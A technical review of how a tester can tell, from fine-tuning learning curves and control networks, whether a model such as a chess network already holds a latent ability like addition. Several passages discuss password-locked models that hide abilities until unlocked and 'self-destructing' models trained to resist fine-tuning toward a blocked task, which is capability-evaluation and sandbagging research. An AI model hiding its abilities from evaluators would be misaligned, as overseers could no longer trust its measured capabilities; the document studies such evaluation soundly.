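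The code also shows why EDL per example rises. Suppose there are 64 possible code numbers, so an unfamiliar square takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits to encode and a familiar one takes none. Early on, nearly every example takes 6 bits, but the test loss is also close to 6 bits because most squares are still unfamiliar. EDL is the difference between the two, summed over the examples, so it starts out small. As the network learns more of the board, the test loss falls and the difference grows. Once it has learned every square, the total stays at 384 bits, so further examples lower EDL per example.

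Compare this with a learner that already knows four rules and needs one example to choose between them. The average EDL per example, in bits, would be:

| Training examples | Choosing one of four known rules | Learning the secret code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.38 |

The smaller datasets are essential because a tester who measured EDL only at 100 and 1,000 examples would see it fall in both columns and could easily conclude that the network had already learned the code.

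The format of the answers also causes trouble in the first few examples. The model learns the format from them, so EDL per example starts high and then drops. If the model also has to learn the content, EDL rises again later. An early drop can therefore occur even when training is teaching the model the capability, so the tester has to continue until any second rise would have appeared. Scoring only the answer, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, removes some of the effect of format.

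They describe these models as illustrations, not accounts of how real networks learn. The rising phase depends on the task having many separate parts. A network that learned addition from scratch by finding one general rule might show hardly any rise. Its falling curve would then look like elicitation, even though the examples had taught it the rule.

### Training a hundred weights

Limiting the number of examples or the number of trained weights can keep fine-tuning from teaching a model much. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and others trained only a few randomly chosen weights in a language model. They compared its performance with that of the same model before training and after full fine-tuning.

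Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the difference between those two scores. Recovering 95 per cent of it took thousands or tens of thousands of weights. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share recovered. The result held for models of different families and sizes, including reasoning models.

A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits of information, or about 400 characters of plain text, however many examples the model trained on. A change this small seems unlikely to contain a method for solving varied problems, so most of the method must already have been in the other weights.

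Recovering half of the gap doesn't mean recovering half of an ability, because the first half of the improvement may be largely format, which takes few bits. "Up to half" also describes only the best cases. The 95 per cent figure covers more of the ability but is weaker evidence that the ability was already there, because training a few thousand weights can achieve a lot without pretraining, as Frankle and colleagues found with randomly initialised image networks. A tester who uses this method on a chess model should also train the same number of weights in a randomly initialised one for comparison.

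### Models that never saw the subject

The tester also needs to calibrate against a model that certainly lacks the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made such models by filtering a hazardous area of biology out of the pretraining data. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing subject after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about it.

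A password-locked model that recovers after one demonstration needs far less data than the filtered models did, but this contrast exaggerates the difference between latent and absent abilities in general. The filtered models lacked knowledge, much of which consists of separate facts that a model cannot work out from one another. Learning such facts is unavoidably slow, as in the toy model with many concepts. Addition, however, follows from a short rule, so a model that has never seen a sum may still learn it from a modest number of examples. A filtered model is therefore a good comparison when testing for hidden knowledge, but a poor one when testing for hidden arithmetic.

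### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

Most natural cases lie between these extremes, because nobody has deliberately put the ability in or kept it out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-weight model became substantially better at reasoning problems, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on unseen solutions fell.

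The 29 solutions were evidently not enough to teach just any model to reason, so the 32-billion-weight version must have had something the smaller ones lacked. The smaller models' loss fell, which suggests that they learned to predict what such solutions look like without getting better at solving problems. This is the same kind of difference between format and content as in the toy models.

Larger models also have more weights to train, which could have explained the result. The experimenters therefore repeated the experiment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter that had 0.03 per cent as many trainable weights, and the large model still improved substantially. If that percentage is of the full model, the adapter had roughly 10 million weights, far fewer than either smaller model has in total. But that is still more than enough to store 29 solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned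 only a little information.

The paper concludes that reasoning may be "partially latent" in larger models. The qualification is needed because a larger model may have better reusable features and learn more from each example without already being able to reason in this way. Hernandez and colleagues found that English pretraining replaced more Python training data in larger models, but this doesn't mean those models could already write Python. Each of the 29 examples was also a long text that spelled out a method step by step, so counting them as 29 labels understates the amount of training data. A model with 32 billion weights and no exposure to mathematical reasoning could serve as a control to separate these explanations, but it would be very expensive to train.

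A more basic difficulty with general language models is knowing whether a skill was already present. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that most of the gains from later training come from drawing out behaviour already in the pretrained model, though it accepts that such training can teach new skills. It says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered the skill in pretraining. That assumption is reasonable for a model trained on much of the web. It would be a poor default for a model trained only on chess moves, because the tester can inspect the data and has good reason to expect no examples of adding numbers.

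### What changes with a new head

Nearly all of these experiments used language models that kept their original output heads. Such a model can already write "42" before fine-tuning, and if it has learned arithmetic from text, it has also learned to connect the result of a calculation to the right digits. Fine-tuning only has to make it use that connection. Greenblatt and colleagues define possessing a capability as showing it in response to some reasonable prompt, so by their definition a chess network that adds perfectly in its middle layers does not possess the ability.

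Training has to connect a new head to the capability, which requires a minimum number of examples. Each of the 199 sums has its own row of weights in the head, initially random, and training raises a row's score only on examples where that sum is the answer. If 150 never appears as an answer, the network will almost never choose it, whatever its body has computed. With 30 random training questions, about 82 per cent of unseen questions have an answer that never appeared in training, and with 300, about 18 per cent do. The invented chess network could therefore reach 90 per cent after 300 sums only if the tester had chosen them to cover more of the possible answers.

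However much latent ability this network has, it would need more than the single demonstration that unlocks a language model. The 199 answers also behave like the separate concepts in the toy model, so EDL per example may rise at first even if the body can already add. The tester should check whether the positive control, fitted with the same head, shows the same rise before taking it as a sign that training taught the network to add.

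A different head would reduce the problem. A head that outputs a single number needs no separate weights for each sum, and a head that outputs each digit separately has only 22 outputs to learn, two for the hundreds and ten each for the tens and units. But each head suits a particular kind of network body. A body that represents the total as a quantity may work well with the single-number head and poorly with the digit head, because the units digit is not a weighted sum of anything the body has computed.

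## Can pretraining speed up learning of a capability the model does not have?

The password-locked models learned quickly because they already had the ability. But pretraining can also speed up learning when it could not have supplied the ability, as when a model is pretrained on random labels or strings of brackets. A tester needs to know how many examples such pretraining saves, because a chess network with no latent ability could still need that many fewer examples than a network trained from scratch.

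### Starting weights of a better size

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Transfusion*, 2019) took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to diagnose diseases, including diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A network can't learn diagnosis from ImageNet's pictures of everyday things. They also started a network from random weights whose mean and variance in each layer matched those of the pretrained weights. The scores below are for ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million weights, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

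| Training images | Pretrained | Random, pretrained statistics | Random, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| 100,000 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |

With 10,000 images, copying only the mean and variance of the pretrained weights gave nearly three-quarters of the advantage of pretraining. By interpolation between the dataset sizes on a logarithmic scale, the default network would need about 33,000 images to match the pretrained network and 24,000 to match the one with copied statistics, or about 3.3 and 2.4 times as many. These estimates are rough because there is no measurement between 10,000 and 50,000 images, and because Raghu and colleagues used one standard group of settings instead of tuning each network.

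Copying the statistics also made training faster, and shuffling the pretrained weights within a layer had a similar effect. In the experiments with a frozen GPT-2, matching the statistics recovered most of the benefit on some tasks, but not on CIFAR-10.

Part of the gap also came from the network's size. With only 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2 to 94.6. A simpler network about a third as large scored 93.6 without pretraining and 93.9 with it.

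The pretrained weights contained some useful features, mostly in the lowest layers. Reusing the first layer alone gave the largest single gain in training speed. But Raghu and colleagues got the same gain by filling that layer with Gabor filters, stripe detectors that can be generated with a short formula. A network can therefore benefit from features that were not learned from data.

*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) did something similar for transformers. In each attention layer, the initial product of the query and key weights was close to the identity matrix, so each position drew mainly on positions with similar features. The product of the two matrices that produce the layer's output was close to the negative identity, so the layer subtracted some of what it gathered. Both patterns are common in pretrained transformers, particularly those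 for images. Without any pretraining, this initialisation raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and more than 4 per cent on ImageNet.

These gains are in accuracy, so they don't show how many images the method saves. They do suggest that a fresh transformer with default initial weights is a weak baseline. If the chess network beats that baseline but not a fresh network with weights set in this way, chess training may have given it only a convenient attention pattern.

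### Learning from random labels

Pretraining can also speed up later learning when the pretraining labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, gave 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs random labels and trained an image network to memorise them. They then trained it on 25,000 other photographs, and it often learned faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. They had rescaled the weights to their original size after pretraining, so the size of the weights cannot explain the faster learning.

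Their explanation is that the network had adapted to the photographs themselves. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so small patches of a photograph differ a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine detail. The *covariance matrix* of the patches, Σₓ, records how much they vary in each direction. The weights of a fresh network have no preferred direction, and random labels do not favour one either, so only the variation in the images can shape the first layer. Maennel and colleagues prove, for normally distributed inputs, that the covariance matrix of the trained weights, Σ_w, then has the same principal directions:

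if Σₓv = σ²v, then Σ_w v = τ²v

Here v is a direction, and σ² and τ² are the variances of the data and the weights along it. They call this *alignment*. In their experiments on photographs, alignment was approximate, and τ generally rose and then fell as σ increased.

To test the explanation, the researchers drew new first-layer weights at random from a distribution with the learned covariance. A simple network that started from these weights learned as fast as one pretrained on random labels, within measurement error. They also computed good starting weights for three layers directly from the images. After 100 training steps, a network with these computed weights got 40 per cent of test images right, while one with ordinary random weights got 31 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 56 and 53 per cent.

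Pretraining on random labels can also slow later learning. When Maennel and colleagues changed the initial size of the weights and the number of random classes, the pretrained network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. Its later layers had become specialised for the labels it had memorised. As soon as the task changed, many neurons in those layers stopped responding to most images, and the network lost much of its capacity. Wider networks had enough neurons left to avoid most of the damage.

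These results are about the number of training steps. In the main example, pretraining on random labels lowered final test accuracy on real labels, whether it sped up or slowed down the later training. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect pretraining on random labels to reduce the number of examples a network needs.

A tester could build a similar control for the chess network by training a copy on real positions with the moves shuffled among them. This copy would adapt to boards and counters without learning to play. It might still learn to use the counters to tell positions apart, which could help with sums.

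### Music, code and brackets before language

Other experiments pretrain on data that has real structure but does not contain the tested ability. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs on music, computer code or artificial symbols, froze them, and fitted new word embeddings on Spanish text. The embeddings could adapt to individual Spanish words, but only the frozen LSTM could connect one word to another.

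They scored the models by *perplexity*. A perplexity of N means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among N equally likely words. The last column of the table converts perplexity to bits and gives the share of the gap between pretraining on random words and pretraining on Spanish that each kind of pretraining closed.

| Pretraining data | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of gap closed |
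|---|---|---|
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Flat brackets | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

In the nested data, every symbol appears twice and the pairs fit inside one another like brackets. In the flat data, the pairs can cross. The flat data differs from random words only in that each word appears again some distance later, but pretraining on it still closed almost half of the gap. Learning to match a word with its earlier occurrence evidently helps an LSTM with Spanish, even though the pretraining data contained no sentences.

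The brackets still carried some information about Spanish. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky drew the symbols with the frequencies of Spanish words, and took the distances between flat pairs from those between related words in Spanish sentences. The frequencies cannot explain the gain, because the random words had the same ones, but the distances might explain some of it. The experiment also used a fixed amount of Spanish, so it does not give a data multiplier.

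*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to pretraining on music and attributes the benefit to attention weights that have learned to track distant and nested relationships.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, measured how much training data pretraining can save. They trained transformers briefly on artificial languages and then on English web text, with all the weights trainable. The best of these languages consisted of many types of brackets that could cross, as in ([)]. A model with a billion weights, trained first on about 30 million tokens of this language, needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the final loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 1.63 billion. That is a saving of 33 per cent, or a data multiplier of about 1.5.

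Not all pretraining data had this effect. In smaller models, pretraining on random strings or on repeating strings such as 123123 raised the final loss on English. Hu and colleagues also generated three imitations of the bracket language that had the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but did not follow its matching rule. All three were less useful than the original language. Even the best language became harmful if the model trained on it for too long.

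They also checked whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that mattered most for the bracket task. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half. The model did much better than when they kept a random half, which is good evidence that it reused some of the same mechanisms for English.

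### Learning to add after removing duplicates

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the chess-and-addition test. The researchers pretrained small transformers on sequences produced by simple programs, then trained them on a fixed amount of data for several tasks, including addition. One program removes duplicates from a list, and another is a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs.

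| Pretraining | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates, all layers kept | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing duplicates, only attention kept | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton, all layers kept | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |

In the retrieval task, the model must find the value that goes with a given key in a list of 30 pairs. The addition task uses two five-digit numbers, and reversed addition uses ten-digit numbers written backwards.

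Attention weights from a model pretrained to remove duplicates raised accuracy on addition by 22 points, even though removing duplicates involves no arithmetic. A chess network with the same lead over one trained from scratch might only be good at looking back through a sequence for a particular symbol, but a tester might well conclude that it could already add.

This benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues kept the other layers too. With all the weights from pretraining on duplicate removal, the model did worse at addition than one with no pretraining. A network can therefore contain a useful operation that doesn't help it learn a new task until the tester resets the layers around it.

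Accuracy dropped sharply when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, so these gains, unlike those in medical imaging, did not come from the size of the weights. When they shuffled the symbols in the pretraining sequences instead, accuracy fell to the level of a model without pretraining.

They then tried the method on larger datasets, using the most helpful programs. After 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, a model needed 55 per cent of the usual English text to reach the same loss, and 67 per cent of the usual computer code. For mathematical problems, it needed 86 per cent of the usual data after 10.4 million procedural tokens. These figures correspond to data multipliers of about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. For English, keeping only the feedforward layers reduced the requirement to 42 per cent, a multiplier of 2.4.

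### A better fresh model removes some of the saving

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used more complex automata, in which a small random neural network updates a grid of cells. Each sequence has its own update rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these sequences before training them on English, code or mathematics.

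In the main comparisons, models with up to 3 billion weights that were first trained on automaton data ended with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity than models trained from scratch. They reached the final perplexity of the models trained from scratch with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the automaton data. Dan Lee and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method, and the advantage held at several model sizes.

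Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments with a 400-million-weight model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. At first they found a similar gain, 5.4 per cent in perplexity. Then they reduced the spread of the random initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This improved the fresh model by 9.0 per cent and eliminated the difference between it and the pretrained one.

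So tuning the learning rate is not enough to make a model trained from scratch a fair comparison. The tester should also try several scales for the initial weights, particularly in the embeddings. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automaton data after the change, and doing so might have restored some benefit.

Some of the saving did remain when data was scarce. Another set of experiments trained a model with 336 million weights on a fixed amount of English, using the best initialisation for each method. Pretraining on brackets or automata still lowered the loss with 50 million or 100 million tokens of English, but the advantage was gone with a billion. A test for latent ability uses small training sets, so the advantage at 50 million and 100 million tokens is the more relevant result.

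Stern and colleagues are better known for a different comparison, in which training on the artificial data used part of a fixed computing budget. This never worked better than using the whole budget to train on English. The tester can set this result aside because the chess network has already been pretrained.

Stern and colleagues also cast doubt on a more surprising finding by Dan Lee and colleagues, that automata prepare a model for English better than English itself does, even when the English preparation uses ten times as many tokens. In such comparisons, researchers typically start a new learning-rate schedule and reset the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) between the English-first model's two phases of training. Stern and colleagues found that the reset made their own English control worse, so at least part of the advantage of automata may have come from interrupting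 the English-first model's training.

The two bracket studies disagree about how much of the early training lasts. Stern and colleagues found that models quickly became worse at predicting the artificial data once English training began, and they suspect that the useful structure is overwritten too. Hu and colleagues found that the model still used the attention heads it had developed during bracket training. They could both be right, because a head can still attend to matching items after the model has lost the information about which brackets match.

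### How much saving needs no latent ability?

These are the savings that can be expressed as data multipliers over a fresh model:

| What pretraining supplied | New task | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of ImageNet weights | Eye disease, 10,000 images | about 2.4 |
| Crossing brackets | English | 1.5 |
| Simple programs | English, code, mathematics | 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 |
| Simple programs, only feedforward layers kept | English | 2.4 |
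| Neural cellular automata | English, code, mathematics | 1.3 to 1.6; about 1 in the reproduction with smaller embeddings |

None of the language models had seen any English before the main training, yet they learned it from less data than a fresh model needed. A twofold advantage over a fresh model is therefore no evidence of a hidden ability. In the hypothetical chess experiment, the advantage fell from tenfold to twofold when the tester found a better fresh network, which would put it within the range of this table.

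The savings in the table are a minimum that any claim of latent ability has to exceed, but exceeding them does not prove the claim. Most of these experiments used hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and Hernandez and colleagues found that the multiplier from English to Python grew as Python data became scarcer, so with 300 examples, unrelated pretraining might save much more than half the data. On the retrieval task, a fresh model got 11 per cent right, and one given attention weights from a model trained to remove duplicates got 89 per cent with the same training data. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much more data the fresh model would have needed to match this, but it could be a great deal.

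English is also an unusual task, because much of what a model has to learn is words and facts that no bracket language contains. A task that depends mostly on matching symbols should benefit more from bracket pretraining. The floor for sums could be well above 2, so the tester has to measure it with controls pretrained on unrelated data.

The tester needs more than one such control. Learning to copy random strings, which seems a natural choice for the chess test, made Hu and colleagues' models worse at English, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments the attention weights from copying greatly improved retrieval. A tester who tried only one control could badly underestimate how quickly a network without the ability can learn sums. It would be better to pretrain several controls, on copying, brackets, removing duplicates and automata, and compare the chess network with whichever learns sums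 fastest. Each control should be the same size as the chess network, and the tester should also try keeping only some of the control's layers.

### Is a general operation an ability too?

One could reply that these gaps are not false alarms, because finding a matching symbol or working out a rule from a few examples is a real ability. It may even be more important than addition, because it could make many different tasks easier to learn. An evaluator who wants to know whether a game-playing model is becoming more general would presumably want to find it.

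This is a good reason to look for such operations, but it changes the claim. The chess network might be able to retrieve an item from a list without being able to add, and a learning curve for addition can't show which ability it has. The tester should test retrieval directly, for example by training the network to report which piece stands on a square named in the counters. If it learns this much faster than the controls and has no further advantage on sums, retrieval is the better explanation.

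The operations are also less general than the reply suggests. Keeping all the layers of a network pretrained on removing duplicates improved sorting but lowered the score on reversed addition from 76.4 to 44.6 per cent. Pretraining on the automaton improved reversed addition but not retrieval. A tester would therefore need to see fast learning on several quite different tasks before describing a network with one of these operations as more general.

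The reply also doesn't cover every cause of a gap. Random weights of a suitable size cannot retrieve, match or infer anything, but they still reduced the number of retinal photographs a network needed by more than half.

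## Can a capability be present and still be slow to appear?

A network may learn sums quickly even if it could not add beforehand, and one that can already add may learn the new task no faster than an untrained network, or even more slowly. Pretraining clearly helped the Othello transformer of Vafa and colleagues to judge which colour had more tiles, but the transformer would seem to have learned nothing useful about the board if we looked only at how it generalised from random labels.

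### When the format gets in the way

In the addition test, the numbers enter through the two move counters. Suppose the chess network adds up the values of the pieces perfectly. That computation takes its input from the board, and playing chess doesn't require a path to it from the counters. Fine-tuning would have to build that path, which might take as many examples as learning addition from scratch. New input symbols, such as a plus sign, cause a similar problem because the network's body has never processed them.

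To check for this, the tester could present the same sums using chess pieces. A queen and a knight on the left half of the board would stand for 12, a rook on the right half for 5, and the answer would be 17. If the chess network learns these sums much faster than the controls, but has no advantage when the numbers are given in the counters, it can probably add but has trouble using numbers in that form.

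An unfamiliar format can be a problem even inside a model's own domain. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose chess moves. One format gave the whole game so far as a single block of standard notation, while the other put each move in a separate message, with the user and the model taking turns. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5 per cent to just over 25 per cent among the prompts that reliably produced moves.

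Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between prompts that used the single block, and the resulting models usually chose the same moves. The models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned models was as reliable as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting. It made illegal moves at most about 0.25 per cent of the time. The chat model may have had a similar ability that fine-tuning failed to bring out, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the two models are different.

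The format may not fully explain the results. The post was originally titled *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, and a commenter who thought this oversold the results suggested the present title. He asked how many examples the fine-tuning had used, whether anyone had searched for a good learning rate, and whether there was more than one run per format. He expected an odd format to require many more examples, but not a huge number. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have used a very small LoRA adapter. The training moves were the best of several that the model itself had proposed, so the worse format may have supplied worse examples.

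Prompting results make it more plausible that the format was at least partly responsible. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a later chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The two changes that helped most were including three worked examples in the prompt and having the model repeat the whole game before giving its next move. Three examples can hardly teach a model chess, so most of the ability must have been there already.

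### When pretraining makes a network harder to retrain

A network may also have lost some of its ability to learn, as in the small language models in which Hernandez and colleagues found ossification. For each model size, they estimated how much Python a model would need to get within 1 per cent of the best performance it could reach with unlimited data. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, the small pretrained models remained behind those trained from scratch. Pretraining still helped when data was scarce, so this kind of ossification is mainly a danger in tests with large training sets.

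Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that earlier training can do harm even when the task stays the same. They trained an image network on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then continued on the whole dataset, which they call a *warm start*. A network trained on the whole dataset from the beginning fitted the training images equally well but did better on new ones. The table gives accuracy on new images, in per cent, with two common optimisers, SGD and Adam.

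| Images | Fresh, SGD | Warm start, SGD | Fresh, Adam | Warm start, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 56.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |

The warm-started network had already learned to classify many of these images, so it had relevant abilities, but it still ended up worse than a network trained from scratch. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause some of the drop in performance. Other learning rates and batch sizes could close the gap, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights.

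In another experiment, Ash and Adams trained a network on one dataset and then on varying amounts of a different one. The first round of training often helped when the second dataset was small, but hurt beyond a certain size. When the two datasets were very different, a fresh network sometimes did better at every size. Addition is very different from chess, so a chess model might learn addition worse than a fresh network would, even from a small training set.

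Their remedy, *shrink and perturb*, changes every weight before the second round:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

λ is a number between 0 and 1. In a simple network without constant terms, shrinking all the weights reduces the network's confidence but leaves its highest-scoring answer unchanged. The weights can therefore become easier to train without losing what the network has learned. With λ at 0.3, the method did at least as well as both a warm start and a fresh one. A tester could try it on the chess network, but should first check that the shrunken network still chooses good moves, because the argument above does not cover transformers.

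These experiments probably overstate the danger for more carefully trained networks, because Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that augmentation brought warm-started networks close to fresh ones, and that adding shrink and perturb, along with a penalty on large weights, narrowed the remaining gap.

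Longer training on changing tasks can do much more damage. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did no better than a linear network, although the tasks had not become harder. This decline in the ability to learn is called *loss of plasticity*. In a second experiment, a network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

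Many of the networks' internal units had become inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and so did resetting a small fraction of little-used units throughout training. Plasticity also declined in a simulated robot that learned to walk by trial and error, even though the ground never changed. As the robot learned, its behaviour changed, and so did the data it trained on. A game program that learns by playing against itself may have a similar problem. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is less likely to, since it learned from a fixed collection of games.

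Language models show the same effect, but much more weakly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve. The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less well after each further cycle. The results of a model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens. The largest model's results improved at first, by more than 1.5 per cent. These changes are relative to each model's result after the first cycle, so a decline does not mean that a fresh model would have learned Vietnamese faster.

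### Overtraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of that skill. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

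The explanation Springer and colleagues propose is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They work this out for a two-layer linear network of width d, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if someone then adds random noise of variance γ² to the weights, the feature also raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ. Learning it is therefore worthwhile only if

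σ > 2dγ²

Eventually the remaining features are too weak to meet this condition, and further pretraining makes the altered network worse. In experiments with small language models, fine-tuning had an effect similar to that of random noise. A lower learning rate does less damage, but may also prevent the model from learning the new task properly. Even with the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on two of six new tasks, and after fine-tuning on four of the six, it worsened predictions of the original kind of text.

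The second kind of damage matters for latent abilities because fine-tuning can destroy an ability that the chess network picked up during pretraining. The network might lose its ability to add before the new head has learned to use it. Training the head first, to avoid distorting the features, also reduces this risk. The tester can also run the test on earlier saved versions of the network. If one of them learns sums faster than the final version, the final version's slow learning is not good evidence that it can't add.

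A single pretraining setting can also affect how much a model gains from fine-tuning. *Weight decay* shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that language models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, and that a model could be worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. Two chess networks that play equally well could therefore have quite different learning curves when trained to do sums.

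The tester can measure this general handicap with a task that chess could not have taught. For example, the tester could assign a secret code number to each of the 100 values of one counter and train the network to report that number whatever the other counter shows. If the chess network learns the code more slowly than a fresh network, its slow learning of sums may have nothing to do with addition.

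### Networks trained to resist

Someone can also make a network hard to adapt on purpose. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to let developers release a model that anyone can adapt to useful tasks but not to a particular harmful one. They measure the advantage of pretraining with n examples as

advantage = best score from the pretrained weights − best score from random weights

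where both get the same number of attempts at finding good training settings. This is the vertical gap between the two learning curves, and the aim is to reduce it to zero or less for the harmful task. An attacker would then do just as well to start from scratch.

Their method uses *meta-learning*, which means training a model for how it will respond to later training. Each round has two parts:

1. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning the model, with a new head, for a few steps on the harmful task.
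2. Adjust the original weights so that the fine-tuned model does worse on the harmful task, while the original still does well on a permitted one.

In the experiment, the permitted task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The biographies used "they" for everyone because, with the original pronouns, a randomly initialised model got over 90 per cent right after ten examples, so pretraining could add little. The model under test was BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Henderson and colleagues then attacked it with 50 fine-tuning runs for each training set, varying the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers they froze.

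The blocked model's learning curve for gender nearly matched the random model's at every number of examples, and the blocked model could still identify professions. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information from the features without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model.

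A tester who saw only the two curves for gender would conclude that pretraining had contributed nothing, when the blocking procedure had removed its contribution. But the experiment does not show that the blocked model kept a hidden ability to identify gender, because the procedure may have destroyed the useful features instead of making them hard to reach.

Such resistance may also not last long against a determined attacker. Henderson and colleagues tested one pair of tasks on one small model, and left adapters and other methods of attack to future work. They expect attackers to get round some blocks, and note that resetting parts of the network could help them, though it would also lose some of the benefit of pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they had never learned the blocked subject, so this is not evidence that an existing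 ability can be blocked for long.

To block a task in this way, a developer needs examples of it. A developer is unlikely to have blocked addition in a chess model, but an evaluator of a model with dangerous uses has more reason to worry. As a precaution, the evaluator can test several versions of the task built from different data, since Henderson and colleagues did not show that a block carries over to related datasets.

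### When the examples carry too little information

Another objection is that supervised fine-tuning may be too inefficient to reveal what a model can do. Good examples are expensive, so the tester may have only a few. These examples may also demonstrate a method that suits people, when the model could do better with its own. And some abilities, such as learning from experience over a long interaction, may emerge without direct training, in which case direct training may not be able to bring them out.

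The usual argument is that a model that already has an ability needs very little information to start using it. The password-locked models support this, since they often needed only one demonstration, but they could already express their answers. A chess network with a new head must first learn to do that, so the argument is much weaker for it than for a language model that is performing below its ability.

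If the chess network can add, the test may reveal it only within a narrow range of training-set sizes. With 30 sums, the network may still be learning to use the new head, so a failure is weak evidence that it can't add. With 3,000 sums, the fresh network in the invented example gets 90 per cent right, so the chess network has little room to do better. If learning to use the head takes as many examples as learning addition from scratch, the test cannot detect the ability at any size.

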